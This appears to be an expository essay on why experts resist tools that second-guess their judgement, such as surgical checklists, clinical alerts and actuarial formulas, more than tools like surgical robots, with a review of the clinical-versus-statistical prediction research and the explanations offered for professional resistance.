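# Why experts resist tools that second-guess their judgement more than tools that extend their hands

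## The claim and how it can be tested

One hypothesis is that professionals resist tools that second-guess their judgement more than tools that extend their hands. A tool that extends the hands carries out a decision the professional has already made, as when a surgical robot moves an instrument where the surgeon steers it. Tools that second-guess judgement comment on the decision or check that nobody has skipped a step. For example, a prescribing system may warn a doctor that two drugs interact, or a nurse may read a checklist aloud before the first incision.

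*The Checklist Manifesto* (Gawande, 2009) gives a much-quoted example. Atul Gawande, an American surgeon, had led the testing of the World Health Organization's surgical checklist in eight hospitals. The checklist has nineteen items on one page and takes about two minutes. Complications fell during the trial, yet surgeons in several places threw the team out of their operating rooms. Gawande wrote that if the checklist had been a medical device, surgeons would have lined up at conference booths to try it and badgered their administrators to buy it. They had responded that way to surgical robots, which cost $1.7 million each and, by his account, had raised costs massively while improving results only modestly for a few operations.

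Gawande's own figures show less resistance to the checklist than the contrast suggests. The trial results came out in January 2009, and by the end of that year about 10% of American hospitals had adopted the checklist or taken steps towards adopting it, which is not obviously slow. Of the 250 or so staff who answered a survey after three months of use, 93% said they would want the checklist used if they were having an operation themselves. Even if the checklist did fare worse than the robot, the two differ in many ways besides the one at issue.

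### What the claim says

The claim is about how one kind of expert responds to two kinds of tool, not about whether experts dislike machines or whether surgeons are more stubborn than pilots. A test should keep the kind of expert fixed, because attitudes vary a good deal even within a single hospital. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, found that nurses typically viewed decision-support software more favourably than doctors did, and junior doctors more favourably than senior ones, though only a few of the 67 papers they reviewed made those comparisons.

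The descriptive form of the claim is that experts usually resist tools that comment on their judgement more than tools that extend their hands. The causal form adds that they do so because the tools comment on their judgement. The descriptive form could be true and the causal form false if tools that comment on judgement also happened to be less accurate, more irritating or marketed less well. Both forms would be false if experts resisted tools that extend their hands, such as expensive new instruments, about as much or more.

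### Two kinds of tool

A *manipulation aid* carries out what the expert has already decided, with more reach, steadiness or speed. A *judgement-checking tool* independently assesses what the expert should conclude or do, or checks that someone has taken the required steps.

The common surgical robot is a clear manipulation aid. The surgeon sits at a console, watches a three-dimensional picture from inside the patient and moves instruments mounted on mechanical arms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, states in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* that the device is "not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control.

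A drug-interaction warning is just as clearly a judgement-checking tool. It interrupts after the doctor has already decided on a prescription and entered it, and the doctor then either changes the order or dismisses the warning.

Risk scores are harder to classify because a probability alone does not include a recommended action. Anaesthetists in Utrecht, for example, used a score that estimates a patient's chance of nausea and vomiting after surgery from age, sex, smoking, medical history and the type of operation and anaesthetic. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* uses a distinction between *assistive* rules, which give only a probability, and *directive* rules, which also recommend an action. Under the definition above, both are judgement-checking tools, because even a probability is a verdict on what to conclude.

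Doctors in one Utrecht department seem to have resisted a risk score less when it came with a treatment recommendation. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes two studies there. The first randomised 79 physicians, who between them treated over 12,000 patients, either to see each patient's percentage risk of being sick on screen or to work as usual. Those who saw it gave more preventive drugs, but their patients were sick just as often. Physicians told the researchers that a number alone took effort to use, and that a recommendation might make it easier. The researchers then reintroduced the same score with a recommendation attached. This time practice changed more, and fewer patients were sick. The second study compared periods before and after the change, without randomising, and 34 of its 42 attending physicians had taken part in the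 first trial and received its results, which may explain some of the improvement. Still, the result is evidence against any simple rule that experts resist a tool more when it tells them more plainly what to do.

Checklists are among the milder tools for checking judgement. An item about antibiotics is used to confirm that the patient has had them, not to assess whether the operation is a good idea. Similarly, one of the investors Gawande interviewed said that a checklist for buying shares was not a formula and did not tell him what to buy.

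Some tools both second-guess the surgeon's judgement and extend the surgeon's hands. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) classified 49 robots and found that 42 (86%) were wholly under the surgeon's continuous control. Three could generate a plan for the individual patient. One of these designs a bone-cutting plan for a knee or hip replacement, then mills the bone while the surgeon watches. Its planning function offers a verdict on what to do, while its milling function is a manipulation aid. Knowing who moves the instrument therefore doesn't reliably show which kind of tool it is. Laser eye surgery, for example, is highly automated but involves very little second-guessing. As *Surgery 4.0* describes it, the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye, and the laser then runs the whole sequence by itself.

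Both kinds of tool, as defined, leave the final decision to the expert. Decision support is software that offers a professional a diagnosis, risk estimate, warning or recommendation about a case. American law exempts some of it from regulation as a medical device, partly on the condition that the professional can still make an independent judgement. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which functions qualify. One criterion, as set out by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that the professional can "independently review the basis" of a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it.

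### Four things that pass for resistance

An organisation may decline to buy a tool. Staff who have the tool may not use it, may use it but override its advice, or may only go through the motions, which Gawande called ticking boxes. In that case somebody reads the checklist aloud, nobody listens, and the form shows a perfect score.

Failure to buy a tool and failure to use it need to be measured separately, and different people are sometimes responsible. A hospital buys a robot, but a surgeon decides whether to use it. The most careful count of non-use for medical software is in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022). It divided the number of times clinicians used a voluntary system by the number of times they could have. The pooled rate of use across 55 studies was 34.2%, though it varied enormously between systems. Only those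 55 of the 443 otherwise eligible studies (12.4%) reported use at all.

Clinicians often override a warning to postpone a decision, not because they disagree with it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. The most common reason, in 283 cases, was that they meant to take the blood pressure again. In another 188, they wanted to read the patient's chart first. Some of these clinicians presumably went on to do what the software recommended.

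The four forms of resistance also don't apply equally to both kinds of tool. A pure manipulation aid offers no advice to override, and a surgeon who operates through a robot's arms can hardly just go through the motions of using it. A checklist is free, so refusing to adopt one means something different from refusing to spend $1.7 million on a robot. The one measure that applies to both kinds in roughly the same sense is how often experts use the tool, as a share of the occasions when they could have.

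### What else differs

Surgeons asked for robots, but the checklist came "from the outside in and from the top down", in Gawande's words, through health officials and hospital safety officers. People resent imposed tools of any sort. When hospital leaders offered to force reluctant surgeons to comply, Gawande's team talked them out of it for fear of a backlash.

The two kinds of tool also differ in how heavily they are marketed. Gawande's remark about devices is partly about marketing, since it follows a passage imagining the television advertisements and free lunches that would promote a drug with the checklist's results. Nobody earns a commission on a paper checklist, but some decision support is a commercial product, so this difference does not always hold.

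Another possible explanation is that experts accept the tools they are paid to use, but Gawande offers a partial counterexample. Investors keep what they gain from better decisions, yet the few who had adopted checklists told him that colleagues lost interest when they heard the word. Gawande also cites the psychologist Geoff Smart, who studied 51 venture capitalists. Only about one in eight assessed entrepreneurs with a methodical, checklist-like procedure, although that group had a median return of 80%, against 35% or less for the others. Smart did not assign anyone a method, so the methodical investors may have been better investors anyway. Still, the case suggests that money alone will not persuade experts to use such tools.

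The tools also differ in whether the expert asked for their help. A surgeon chooses when to use the robot, but many warnings appear unrequested during other work. Interruptive medication alerts were the most common type of system in the studies Newton and colleagues reviewed.

How often the tool is wrong may matter more than any of these. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large academic hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which reviewers later classed as clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians accepted the new version better. Some alerts appear at the wrong time because of how they were designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one that told physicians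 to verify a patient's home medicines before the pharmacists had done their part, so physicians had good reason to ignore it. False alarms can also make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss warnings that could have prevented harm, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes.

The last difference is whether anyone keeps a record of the disagreement. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times. In three of the sessions they saw what they believed were AI results, 12 of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The researchers varied whether they said the AI results would be kept or deleted. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance*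 (2023), radiologists agreed with the AI more when they believed its reading would stay in the patient's file, and made more mistakes as a result. Six readers is a very small group, but radiologists have reason to fear a record of disagreeing with the AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a mock-jury experiment in which more than 1,300 people considered the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Participants sided with the patient about 56% of the time when the story mentioned no AI, half the time when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters of the time when the AI had found it.

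*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) allows a cleaner comparison by describing a fictional doctor who gave a cancer patient a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, either on an AI system's advice or against it. American lay people rated the decision 5.16 out of 7 for reasonableness when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when the AI had recommended the standard dose. German physicians also judged the doctor more harshly for going against the AI, but German lay people made no clear distinction.

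Recording experts' disagreements with a tool can reduce one form of resistance while increasing another. A radiologist whose disagreements are recorded is less likely to override the tool on a given day, but has a good reason to oppose installing it. Low override rates in a hospital that keeps such records would therefore be weak evidence that radiologists trust the tool.

### What a fair test needs

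A robot and a checklist differ in all these respects at once, so comparing how readily experts adopt them cannot show which difference is responsible. A fair test would vary only whether the tool extends the expert's hand or second-guesses the expert's judgement. Engineers could build two versions of one system for locating the edge of a tumour. One would steady the surgeon's hand along a line the surgeon has drawn, and the other would display where the line ought to go. Researchers would randomly assign surgeons to a version, supply both free, leave use voluntary, match the error rates and keep no log.

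A test should remove differences in who sells the tool, how it is paid for and who chose it, because these are accidents of history. Recorded disagreement is less accidental, because only a tool that reaches its own verdict can produce it. If experts resist such tools because a contrary verdict may later come up in court, removing the record removes part of what the test is meant to study. A null result in the tumour experiment would count against the idea that experts mind second-guessing in itself, but they might still mind it as hospitals practise it, with disagreements recorded.

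No single kind of evidence comes close to this design. Studies that compare the accuracy of experts and formulas show whether an expert who ignored a formula lost accuracy by doing so, which matters because it is reasonable to reject less accurate advice. They do not show that anyone offered the expert the formula, or that using it would have helped. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules* notes that most studies of diagnostic rules stop at accuracy and never compare the rule with existing practice. Purchase records cover whole countries and many years, but they do not separate what surgeons wanted from what managers and sellers wanted.

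Trials are good at showing what happened to patients after a tool was introduced. When outcomes did not change, a reader needs to know whether the tool failed or the staff ignored it. Most trials of decision support cannot settle this because, as Kouri and colleagues found, few report how much the tool was used. Even with data on both prescribing and nausea, Kappen and colleagues could not separate the effects of a weak model, doctors' hesitation and drugs that worked less well than hoped.

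Override records capture thousands of real decisions but seldom show who was right. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Clinicians overrode 882 of the warnings, but 845 of those overrides were for patients who had taken such a drug before. Clinicians overrode only 37 of the 949 warnings for patients who had not. Knowing that a patient has already tolerated the drug may well justify an override, and the overall override rate of 37% would not have shown how often clinicians were treating patients with prior use.

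Comparing two tools within one profession keeps training and culture constant, though the tools may still differ in price, origin and error rate. Experiments can hold nearly everything constant, but they are less realistic, and an experiment that varies only the advice includes no tool that extends the hands for comparison. Recent deployments of AI involve real stakes and, increasingly, tools good enough that ignoring them leads to worse results. In most of these deployments, however, an employer chose the tool and a company sold it, and the software may change before a study is finished.

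## Contests between expert judgement and statistical formulas

Many psychologists have kept predicting by intuition when they could have used a formula. Since the 1920s, researchers have tested which predicts better by giving an expert and a formula facts about a person, then comparing each prediction with what happened. *Clinical prediction* means combining the facts in one's head, whatever the expert's profession. *Statistical prediction*, also called actuarial or mechanical prediction, means combining them by a fixed rule, table or equation.

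### The early studies

The earliest known contest was about parole. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published an analysis of 3,000 paroled prisoners by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each prisoner, Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and previous record, were favourable. This crude scale separated people well at its extremes. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

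Prison psychiatrists had also judged the prisoners' prospects, and accounts of how well they did differ. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that three psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. Recht describes only two psychiatrists. Their predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for the count. Their predictions of failure were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the count, so one psychiatrist matched it. But the psychiatrists left many cases undecided while the count covered everyone, so the cases they did judge may have been easier.

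In 1941 a study by Wittman found a much wider gap. Hospital psychiatrists met to give a prognosis for patients with schizophrenia who were about to have electroshock therapy. Wittman scored the same patients on a scale of 30 items from their social history and psychiatric examination, with weights chosen by judgement from earlier research. After the treatment, the therapy staff placed each patient in one of five outcome groups. Grove and Meehl give the percentage of correct predictions in each group, read from Wittman's graph:

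| Outcome | Psychiatrists correct | Scale correct | Number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimproved | 49% | 85% | 139 |
| Slightly improved | 34% | 46% | 31 |
| Improved | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Much improved | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |

Over all 343 patients, that comes to about 81% for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists' score is probably too high, because the outcome was a staff judgement that the earlier prognosis may have influenced. Many of the 30 items were also psychiatrists' impressions, including whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in Freud's sense. The scale therefore still depended on psychiatrists to observe the patient, and replaced them only in adding up the items.

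Sarbin's 1943 study of college grades gave the experts a large advantage in information. An equation predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test score and the student's high-school record. Counsellors had both of these, as well as other test scores, a personality inventory, an interviewer's notes and an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and they then interviewed the student themselves. The counsellors predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, but the equation explained 8% more of the variance in men's grades.

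Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed these and other contests in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which he had struggled to get published. He asked whether an expert or a statistical rule predicts more accurately when given a fixed set of facts and a short list of possible outcomes. Meehl found about 20 relevant studies and credited clinicians with a clear win in only one. A later critic found that that study's statistics were inflated. The book ended by warning that "always the actuary will have the final word."

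Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* caused considerable anxiety among clinicians and prompted many new studies. Many of the researchers wanted to show that clinicians predicted better than formulas, and Meehl himself tried to produce such a result. Over the following years, about three fifths of the studies favoured the formula, and the rest found the two roughly equal. Meehl thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions and hoped that formulas would relieve them of the simple ones, though according to Recht he was commonly misread as wanting to do away with clinicians.

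### What the meta-analyses found

William Grove, also at Minnesota, and four colleagues later pooled the whole literature, publishing the full analysis in 2000. They searched for studies in English since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical predictions about health or human behaviour, and found 136, containing 617 separate comparisons. The predictions included medical diagnoses, parole violations, business failures and football results, and the judges ranged from people with no relevant experience to highly trained medical specialists.

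Grove's team took the median difference between the formula and the clinician in each study and converted it to a common scale. They counted a win only if the difference was at least 0.1, a threshold Grove and Meehl call somewhat arbitrary. A difference of 0.1 corresponds to a formula that is right 60% of the time against a clinician who is right 50% of the time, or to correlations with the outcome of 0.57 for the formula and 0.50 for the clinician. The formula won in 64 studies, the clinician won in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. The eight studies the clinician won had no obvious feature in common, so they do not identify a field where experts should trust their own judgement over a formula.

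The rules for including studies mostly favoured the clinicians. In most studies they had all the information in the formula and more, and in none did the formula have more than the clinician. A win for the formula is therefore stronger evidence of a better way of combining facts than a win for a better-informed clinician, who may have won because of the extra information. The team did remove one advantage for clinicians by excluding comparisons that let them withhold judgement on difficult cases while the formula had to predict them all.

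The 64 ties matter to the question of resistance because a psychologist who ignored a formula in one of those areas lost little or no accuracy, and mostly lost time and money instead. Meehl conservatively estimated that a case conference in an American veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar result in 2006 in studies limited to mental health practitioners and strictly statistical methods. Of the 48 comparisons in their most stringent sample, 52% favoured the formula, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinician, as Recht reports. Statistical methods were 13% more accurate on average. A later part of the same project, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, pooled 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians and found that experience improved their accuracy by only about an eighth of a standard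 deviation, so senior clinicians have little reason to assume that the results apply only to beginners.

Medicine is the main field in which the advantage of formulas over experts is in doubt. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, mention a study in which a critical care specialist predicted patients' outcomes better than a standard severity score. However, the specialist had examined the patients, and a newer version of the score later did better than doctors' judgement. Few studies have compared diagnostic rules directly with doctors, and in those the rules have rarely been better overall. Often one method misses fewer sick patients while the other correctly clears more healthy ones, and which is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

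*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) adds that more accurate predictions of illness do not by themselves show that doctors would decide better if forced to follow guidelines. A treatment decision also depends on how good or bad each result would be for the patient.

*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a web page of notes on this research, raises the possibility that experts may do badly in these contests because the tasks are artificial, and points to other experiments in which people judge well under natural conditions. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania that helps check this, because the interviewers made their predictions as part of their ordinary work. Between 1977 and 1978 the parole board decided 743 cases and followed its interviewer's recommendation in all but one. The interviewers also rated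 each prisoner's prospects and risk of further crime.

About a quarter of those paroled had failed within a year, and the interviewers' ratings barely predicted which ones (the largest correlation was 0.06). An equation using only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22. That is still poor prediction, and the equation did better mainly because the interviewers, who had the same facts, did so badly.

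### Why formulas win

Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic, which Recht sets out. Put everyone with the same recorded facts into one group, and let *q* be the share of the group who go on to break parole. Suppose that each prediction *p* is a probability, and that the penalty for it is the squared distance between *p* and the outcome, counting a violation as 1 and a success as 0. The average penalty in the group is then

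*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

and it is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If 30% of a group break parole, predicting 0.3 for everybody gives an average penalty of 0.21. Now imagine an interviewer who sees differences that aren't there, and gives half the group 0.1 and the other half 0.5, regardless of how they will turn out. These predictions have the right average, but the penalty rises to 0.25.

Nobody knows *q* in advance, so a statistical rule uses the rate among similar people in the past. Recht concludes that the contest is nearly rigged, because scoring predictions by their average makes averages the best way to predict. But an expert can beat the group rate by telling apart people whom the formula treats as identical, if the expert has information that the formula lacks and interprets it correctly often enough. Clinicians had extra information in most of the 136 studies but seldom benefited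 from it, which the arithmetic alone doesn't explain. Recht's complaint is stronger where experts pursue something that the score leaves out, as when a doctor or judge weighs how a decision will affect one particular person.

Experts are also inconsistent. Suppose an expert has a personal rule for weighing the facts which, if applied perfectly, would correlate 0.60 with the outcome. The expert does not apply it perfectly, and the actual judgements correlate 0.80 with the rule. If every quantity has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then

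judgement = 0.80 × rule + 0.60 × deviation

where the 0.60 is simply the number that makes the squares of the two weights add up to one. If the deviations are noise, unrelated to the outcome, the expert's accuracy is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. The rule would have explained 36% of the variance in outcomes, and the expert explains 23%.

The deviations might contain some insight. If their correlation with the outcome is *d*, accuracy becomes 0.48 + 0.60*d*, and the expert matches the rule when *d* reaches 0.20. This is a modest standard, but experts seem not to meet it. Dawes and colleagues describe research that divides judgements into a part that a weighted sum of the facts can reproduce, a consistent remainder that might be intuition, and random error. Only the first part had any relation to accuracy.

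In 1970, Lewis Goldberg compared 29 clinicians with equations that imitated their judgements. The clinicians had rated patients as psychotic or neurotic from the patients' profiles on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a widely used questionnaire. Goldberg fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings, without using the true diagnoses, and then tested how well it predicted those diagnoses. Every equation was more accurate than the clinician it imitated. The improvement was small, but by 1981 researchers had replicated it in 15 studies, according to Grove and Meehl. Each equation left out the clinician's lapses as well as any unspoken skill, and on balance this improved accuracy.

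The exact weights matter less than one might expect. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found in 1974 that randomly chosen weights did as well as weights copied from clinicians, as long as each fact counted in the right direction. Facts that predict the same outcome tend to occur together (a prisoner with many convictions is also more likely to have broken prison rules), so different weighted sums rank people in much the same order. Much of a formula's advantage comes from applying sensible weights consistently, which people do not easily learn through practice. Goldberg gave judges immediate feedback on 861 cases, and they still did much worse than an equation that weighted four variables equally.

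### Objections to the evidence

Meehl himself supplied the most famous objection to relying on formulas. In his example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but the professor broke a leg this week and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knew about the cast would override the formula. Clinicians often say that their cases are full of "broken legs", rare but decisive facts that no equation includes.

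Grove and Meehl reply that if clinicians were usually right when they departed from the formula, they would be more accurate than the formula overall, which they are not. A broken leg is also an unusually clear case, because the injury is easy to see and its effects are well known. A parole board that suspects a prisoner's new girlfriend will keep him out of trouble is unsure about both the relationship and its effect on him.

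Grove and Meehl acknowledged that their reply leaves room for some good overrides. Suppose that a clinician and a formula disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Five of these are genuine broken legs, and the clinician is right about all five. In the other 15, the clinician has only weighed the usual facts inconsistently, and is right about four. The formula is therefore right in 11 of the disagreements and the clinician in nine, but a clinician who overrode the formula only for the five broken legs would get five more cases right than the formula alone. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement, and advised clinicians to override rarely and only on very clear evidence.

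How sure clinicians feel is a weak guide to which of their overrides are sound. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* pooled 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy.

Many practitioners answer that they use both methods. Dvoskin and Heilbrun (2001), in *Risk Assessment and Release Decision-Making*, say it is unnecessary to choose between clinical and actuarial prediction of violence, and propose a way to combine them. But the two methods often disagree about a particular person, and Grove and Meehl point out that a dental school cannot both admit and reject the same applicant.

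Letting experts see a formula and adjust its answer worked badly in the few settings where researchers had tried it by 1993. In one experiment, people guessed which of two baseball players had won an award, knowing that the player on the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Baseball experts did worse than people who knew less about the game, apparently because they picked the player on the higher-placed team less often. Both groups would have scored higher if they had always picked that player.

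Combining expert judgement and a formula by a fixed procedure looks more promising. Dawes and colleagues report that a 1990 study of business forecasts recommended giving equal weight to a model and a manager. The managers had inside information that the model lacked, so averaging the two forecasts added that information. It also took away the managers' power to decide, case by case, when the model should count, which clinicians usually want to keep. Dawes and colleagues would rather have experts put what they notice into the formula, where its value can be measured.

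Robert Holt, a psychologist who argued against Meehl's position for many years, thought the contests focused on the wrong step. Before anyone can combine facts about a patient, someone must decide which facts matter and observe them, and Holt believed skilled clinicians contributed most at this earlier stage. He conceded that a formula would often combine the facts at least as well as a clinician.

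In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer. They rated nine features of each slide and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine separate ratings predicted survival modestly well. The pathologists had noticed useful information on the slides but did not combine it well into an overall rating.

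Others object that statistics describe groups while a clinician treats an individual. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, a particular delinquent does not have an 80% chance of doing so, because he is certain either to offend or not to. That certainty would help a clinician only if he knew which outcome to expect. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and may choose a revolver with one bullet or one with five. It would be strange to call the odds irrelevant because there is only one prisoner and one shot. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill similarly argued that if patients were too different to be counted together, a doctor could not learn from past patients either.

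Grove and Meehl accept that the objection raises a real difficulty, because each person belongs to many groups with different rates. An insurer could estimate Meehl's chance of dying within the year from the death rate for 75-year-olds, for 75-year-olds with a damaged heart valve, or for those who also walk five miles a day. Narrower groups fit the person better but contain fewer people, so their rates are less reliable, and just ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 groups. No rule determines how narrow the group should be. A clinician who relies on memories of similar patients has the same problem, usually with far fewer cases.

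Formulas can go out of date as populations change. Grove and Meehl thought this objection weak, because a clinician's experience also goes out of date and a statistician can re-estimate a formula. Dawes and colleagues give the example of formulas for predicting students' results at 82 American law schools. Weights set between a school's old weights and the average for all schools generally predicted the next year's results better than either alone.

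This answer is good only where somebody updates the tool. Recht writes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems, while medical risk scores become ineffective within years but may stay unchanged for decades. A doctor who distrusts an old score that nobody has rechecked may well be right.

The dispute about dangerousness was harder to settle. In 1998 Vernon Quinsey and colleagues called for "the complete replacement of existing practice with actuarial methods" in assessing violent offenders. Thomas Litwack, a psychologist and lawyer, replied in 2001 that research had not shown formulas to be better than clinicians at this task, and that replacing clinicians was premature. The question is hard to test partly because a prediction of violence can prevent the violence. If a psychiatrist warns that a patient is dangerous and the nurses take precautions, the patient may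 not become violent, and a correct warning may look like a mistake. Dawes and colleagues recognise this problem in one study of a psychiatric ward, but object that critics offer a different excuse for each study and no data to support any of them.

Later evidence supports part of Litwack's case. Gottfredson and Moriarty, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgments in Criminal Justice Decisions*, cite a 2005 study of offenders in which *structured professional judgement* predicted violence as well as actuarial scales did. An examiner using this method works through a fixed list of risk factors but reaches the conclusion without a formula. *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* (2020) also finds little evidence that any one validated instrument predicts violence better than another. But these results support checklists more than unaided judgement, because structured judgement gives the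 clinician a list of researched risk factors to work from.

### How far psychologists use formulas

Fifty-five years after Meehl's book, Vrieze and Grove asked 491 American clinical psychologists how they combined information when making predictions (*Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods*, 2009). Of the 183 who replied, 98% used their own judgement and 31% used a mechanical method. The most common reason for not using mechanical methods was a belief that they were conceptually misguided, so many of these psychologists were rejecting the whole approach rather than a particular formula. The amount of discussion of such methods in their graduate courses accounted for much of the difference between users and non-users, which fits Grove and Meehl's view that poor scientific training was probably the main cause of the resistance.

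The true rate of use could be higher or lower than 31%, since nearly two thirds of those surveyed did not answer. The figure also counts anyone who used a mechanical method, however rarely. Some psychologists may have had no suitable formula for their patients, which even Grove and Meehl accept as a reason for not using one. Still, six years later, Fokkema, Smits and colleagues wrote in *Connecting clinical and actuarial prediction with rule-based methods* (2015) that actuarial methods were "still not widely used in clinical practice".

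Psychologists who work for the courts use tools much more. In *Assessment Practices and Expert Judgment Methods in Forensic Psychology and Psychiatry*, Neal and Grisso (2014) asked 434 forensic examiners in several countries about their two most recent cases. The examiners had used at least one structured tool in 74.2% of the 868 cases, and usually several. They most often said they used tools to follow an evidence-based method and to make the assessment more credible. When they used none, the most common reason was trust in their own clinical judgement.

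Most of this tool use did not involve formulas. The survey counted any test, checklist or rating system as a tool, and personality questionnaires were the most common kind. In assessments of violence risk, examiners used the HCR-20, which structures their judgement but leaves the conclusion open, in 35.6% of cases. They used the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, an actuarial scale developed by Quinsey's group, in 17.8%. This fits a preference for tools that leave the verdict to the expert. But forensic examiners do not avoid formulas altogether, since actuarial scales were also among the ten most common tools in assessments of sex offenders.

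Prison and probation services have a longer history with actuarial tools, which by 2006 had been available in corrections for over 25 years (Harris, *What Community Supervision Officers Need to Know About Actuarial Risk Assessment*).

Some psychologists introduced a formula into their own work. In 1971 Dawes showed that a formula could have screened out 55% of the applicants rejected by the University of Oregon's psychology department, without losing anyone it accepted. Before the department relied on the formula, Dawes secretly passed some of the screened-out applicants to the admissions committee, choosing those who seemed to have other strengths. The committee did not notice, and rated none of them highly enough to have any chance of admission. The department adopted the screen and later told applicants the cut-off score, despite some complaints that this was dehumanising. The professors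 had chosen the formula themselves, it spared them tedious reading, and they still made the final selection.

The contests and surveys together show that many psychologists did not use formulas that were at least as accurate as their own judgement, and often more accurate. They do not show that psychologists would have more readily accepted tools that extend their hands, because no study offered them one, and psychologists work mainly by talking and testing, so they have little use for such tools. The closest comparison is with questionnaires such as the MMPI, which psychologists used heavily, happily collecting the scores and then combining them in their heads. But a questionnaire supplies facts and does not carry out a decision, so its popularity does not show how psychologists would have received a tool that does.

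## Explanations for the resistance and what each predicts

Grove and Meehl asked why thousands of licensed professionals still preferred their own predictions after 136 studies, and suggested six reasons, most of them psychological. Sociologists have instead studied how written rules affect an occupation's control over its work. Other researchers reply that experts often have good reason to refuse a tool. Several of these explanations may be true together, but only some predict that experts will mind being second-guessed more than being helped with manual work.

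### Grove and Meehl's six reasons

Grove and Meehl had no data on how much each reason mattered. They first answered 17 objections to formulas on the merits, and thought this left them free to discuss motives.

One explanation is fear of unemployment. If 20 social workers who write reports advising judges on sentences hear that two of them, supervised by a psychologist or statistician, could do the job as well, the other 18 have an obvious reason to object. If this fear explains the resistance, experts whose jobs are safe should not resist. The explanation doesn't fit the surgical checklist well, since nobody proposed replacing surgeons with checklists.

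A threat to self-image could upset experts even if their jobs were safe. Grove and Meehl imagine senior partners in a law firm learning that paralegals with a few years' experience can predict an appeal court's opinions as accurately as the partners can. Although no machine is involved, the partners are unhappy because a skill they were proud of turns out to be fairly common. The same could happen to a manual skill, so a surgeon who is proud of tying fine knots deep inside the body should dislike a robot that lets a beginner tie them equally well. If surgeons welcome such robots but resist a checklist of steps in which nobody takes much pride, self-image is probably not the main reason.

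Many clinicians are also attached to a theory. A psychoanalyst who has spent years explaining patients in terms of their childhood conflicts will dislike hearing that a table with no theory behind it predicts just as well, or that the theory makes predictions worse. If this attachment causes resistance, resistance should be strongest among clinicians who are committed to a theory. They should also object less to a formula that uses their own concepts, such as Wittman's scale, which has items on "oral" and "anal" character.

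Some practitioners believe that formulas dehumanise patients by treating them like laboratory rats. Grove and Meehl reply that choosing a treatment is separate from talking to a patient, so a doctor who prescribes penicillin for a sore throat because studies favour it can still be kind. They call the objection immoral, because a clinician who picks a less accurate method for its warmth is putting their own feelings ahead of the patient's good. If this belief explains the resistance, experts should accept formulas when nobody's dignity is at stake. But Gawande's investors found that their colleagues lost interest in checklists even for buying shares.

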